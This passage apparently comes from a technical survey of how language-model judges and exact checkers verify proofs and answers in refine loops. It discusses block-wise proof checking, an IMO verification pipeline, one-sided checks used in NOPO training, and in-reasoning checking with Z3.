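If the 20 audited cases for GPT-5-mini are typical, half of its apparent false alarms were real errors in proofs mislabelled as correct, and its true false-alarm rate is closer to 8% than 14%. The same correction would presumably lower the single check's rate too, so the audit doesn't prove that recall rose without adding false alarms. The audit also covered only rejected proofs, so it couldn't find mislabelled proofs whose errors the checker had missed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker model, nine in ten of the reviewed objections were baseless, so its extra recall did come with real false alarms.

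The checks also helped inside a refine loop. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) when it answered directly. It scored 17 in a loop with twelve whole-proof checks and 22 in a loop with progressive checks, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the whole-proof checks. These totals come from six problems, so chance could account for several points. On the fifth problem, the score fell from 6 without a loop to 4 with either loop.

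### Rewriting a proof as self-contained blocks

Cutting a proof every few lines can separate a claim from the definition or lemma it relies on. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead had a model rewrite the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checked each block alone, assuming that the earlier results the block cited were proved. A final step turned the objections into a verdict at a chosen level of strictness.

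One of their examples is a faulty solution to an olympiad problem. An early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly takes this to mean that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. In the rewritten proof, the lemma's block includes the proposition's exact wording, and the checker caught the invalid inference.

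The method improved on an ordinary judge in a different way on each of three benchmarks. Both methods flagged a step or passage if any run did.

- The first benchmark has 200 AI-written competition proofs with a label for every step. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both methods had found around 90% of the wrong steps, but block checking falsely flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
- The second has 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Block checking had higher recall and precision, though after eight runs both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors. The papers may contain other errors that nobody has reported, so the true precision is unknown.
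- The third has 16 AI-written research proofs with 24 errors that expert referees identified. In one run with GPT-5.5, block checking had 66% recall and 77% precision, compared with 54% and 76% for the judge.

Flagging fewer correct steps as errors should reduce misdirected revision, but it won't necessarily reduce the number of correct proofs rejected. When Barkallah and colleagues scored whole proofs on the first benchmark, block checking had much higher recall but not consistently higher precision.

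On the referees' benchmark, extra runs raised the recall of block checking from 66% to 71%, but the judge's recall barely changed, as would happen if its repeated runs kept missing the same errors. With only 24 errors, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that presenting the proof differently can expose errors that rereading doesn't.

Checking small pieces explains only part of the improvement. On the competition proofs, a single check of the entire rewritten proof still did better than the judge did on the original, so the rewriting itself must help. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement from splitting a proof into steps and judging each one.

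### Revising and accepting need different strictness

Each check in a refinement loop informs two decisions, whether to revise the answer and whether to accept it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies a different standard to each.

1. The solver writes a proof and improves it once without outside comments.
2. A verifier goes through the proof and writes a bug report, which separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
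3. An optional review deletes items from the report that aren't real problems.
4. The solver revises the proof. It may disagree with an item, and in that case its instructions encourage it to reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
5. The verifier checks the new proof, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

The precise judge shows why revising an answer and accepting it as final need different standards. At a starting accuracy of 60%, 91% of the answers it flags are wrong, but so are 32% of those it passes. That is just below the break-even precision of 33%, so revising a passed answer would do slight harm on average. But a 32% chance of error is high for a final answer, so it makes sense to check again. If the answer passes five independent checks in total, the chance of an error falls to 11%.

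With the blind spots from the example above, an answer that passes five checks still has a 31% chance of being wrong, almost the same as an answer that passes one.

Reviewing the bug report protects correct answers from needless revision. Suppose the broad checker goes first, and the review upholds 90% of its objections to wrong answers and 30% of its objections to correct ones. Recall falls from 80% to 72%, but the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 6%. From a starting accuracy of 90%, one round would then gain 1.8 points, whereas the broad checker alone would lose 0.4. The review has to be somewhat independent of the checker, because a review that repeats the checker's mistakes won't remove its false alarms.

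With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems. In a separate evaluation, the same models scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and picked its best. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline as many times as it took to get a solution, so the two results don't reflect equal amounts of computation. They didn't measure the verifier's error rates. Nor did they test what the review, the solver's option to disagree and the five checks each contributed by removing them. Their impression from long use is that the verifier seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags steps that a mathematician would consider obvious.

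Mahdavi and colleagues measured the effect of the pipeline's strict olympiad prompt, using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and taking the majority of five verdicts. Their figures imply that, for every 100 correct proofs in one test set, the judge accepted about 450 wrong proofs with a general-purpose prompt and 64 with the strict one. It rejected 13 of the 100 correct proofs with the strict prompt and almost none with the general one. Changing the prompt can therefore greatly increase recall without extra runs, with a modest increase in the number of correct proofs rejected.

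The loss was far greater on competition problems with numerical answers, where the strict prompt rejected 84% of the solutions with the right answer. Some of those solutions probably had poor reasoning, which is grounds for rejection under the prompt, but revising them could still make their right answers wrong.

### Exact checks that cover only some of the rules

Some checks have perfect precision because they test conditions that every correct answer must meet. For example, a program might reject a Zebra-puzzle grid that is missing a house or contains a colour that isn't in the puzzle. It never rejects a correct grid, but it accepts well-formed grids that violate the clues.

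In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured several checks of this kind on answers from two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also included a check whose precision is high but not guaranteed, in which a model looked for errors in its own math solutions.

| Check | Precision | Recall | Share of passed answers that were wrong |
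|---|---|---|---|
| Format and domain rules, Zebra puzzles | 100% | 35–56% | 73–78% |
| Public tests, three programming benchmarks | 100% | 82–91% | 20–67% |
| Model checking its own olympiad math | 96–97% | 9–13% | 44–46% |

Acting on an exact check's flags in a refine loop can't lower accuracy, just as with the answer key in the GPT-4 experiment. So if a judge and an exact check are combined to flag whatever either one flags, the judge's precision and recall can only rise or stay the same. But passing the check is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, and a loop that accepted every grid with a valid format would return mostly wrong ones.

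The same asymmetry causes trouble in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if they pass the check, so it also rewards wrong answers that happen to pass. Xu and colleagues propose a method, NOPO, that never rewards passing answers. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and training makes the rejected ones less likely. This penalty is scaled by the share of the 16 that passed. If four passed, the penalty is a quarter of full strength. If none passed, it is zero, because the model has no apparently better answer to move towards. The penalty also fades once a rejected answer has become less likely than it was for the original model.

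NOPO mainly increased the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. On Zebra puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 71.3% of the problems within 16 attempts before training, 74.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 79.4% after NOPO. On CodeContests, ordinary reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt (37.2% against 26.9%), but NOPO did better with 512 attempts (67.0% against 48.5%). A system would need a good checker to pick a correct program out of the 512 and benefit from that lead.

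NOPO also depends on recall. In the main comparison, it did worse than ordinary training only on olympiad math with the 8-billion-parameter model, by less than half a point. In that setting, the checker caught 9% of the wrong answers.

### Checking the reasoning while the model writes it

An exact check can gain recall by looking at more than the final answer. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's reasoning at regular intervals. A copy of the model reads the reasoning so far and lists its current conclusions. In Zebra puzzles, these include who lives in which house, and the logic solver Z3 tests whether they contradict the clues. The original model keeps writing in the meantime. If Z3 finds a contradiction, the system deletes everything written since the copy was made, inserts the feedback and lets the model continue. If the model is still making errors after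 five corrections, the system gives no answer.

Bhat and colleagues also prove a version of the one-round result for reasoning with many steps. Suppose the reasoning is either sound or faulty at each step, and faulty reasoning recovers on its own with probability γ. If the checker's recall is r and its feedback repairs a fault with probability φ, the chance of recovery becomes

r·φ + (1 − r)·γ.

This is at least γ whenever feedback works at least as well as no feedback, however low the recall is. Without false alarms, the check also doesn't disturb sound reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely to stay sound than faulty reasoning is to recover unaided, checking doesn't lower the chance that the reasoning is sound, no matter how many steps are taken.

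On the largest Zebra puzzles, interwhen raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 79.2% to 92.2% with 3% more tokens (a second set of results gives 90.6%). A loop in which a model critiqued complete answers did equally well, at 92.7%, but used 19% more tokens. When both approaches used the exact checks and had up to four attempts, checking during the reasoning reached 99.5%, compared with 97.4% for checking only final answers. Z3 could solve these puzzles without a language model if it has all the clues, so the result matters mainly as a test of the method.

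The gain in recall is clearer on mazes. The questions ask for things like the number of right turns on a path, so a partial check can test almost nothing in the final answer. Accuracy was 88.5% with no checking, 88.8% when only final answers were checked, and 97.9% when the moves were checked during the reasoning. The main risk of false alarms is that the copy misreads the reasoning, which happened in only 5 of about 12,000 cases.

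### Judges from a different model family

Most tasks have no exact check, so the second checker has to be another model. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when solver and judge came from different families, and this difference grew as models improved. Stronger models accepted more of their own wrong answers but fewer of those from other families. Reasoning training had a similar effect on the Qwen models, making them better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but worse at judging their own.

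Similarity between solutions seems to be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues found a link between similar solutions and missed errors, even when the solver and judge came from different model families.

The comparison between families may exaggerate the benefit of switching judges. The results for other families average over many solvers, most of which are weaker than the judge when the judge is strong. Weaker solvers make errors that are easier to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found, and have more room to improve. A fairer test would keep one solver fixed and compare its own verdicts with those of an equally strong model from another family. The gains are also for resampling, so they don't include the damage that false alarms do when the model revises.

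How the system combines the verdicts also matters. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged different judges' scores to choose the best of eight proofs, and the average generally did no better than the best single judge, except when one of the judges had trained on similar data. Averaging, like majority voting, lets one judge's approval cancel another's correct objection. The system would keep that objection if it flagged an answer whenever either judge objected, or if it ran a second checker only on answers that the first one passed, as the adaptive version of SSR does.
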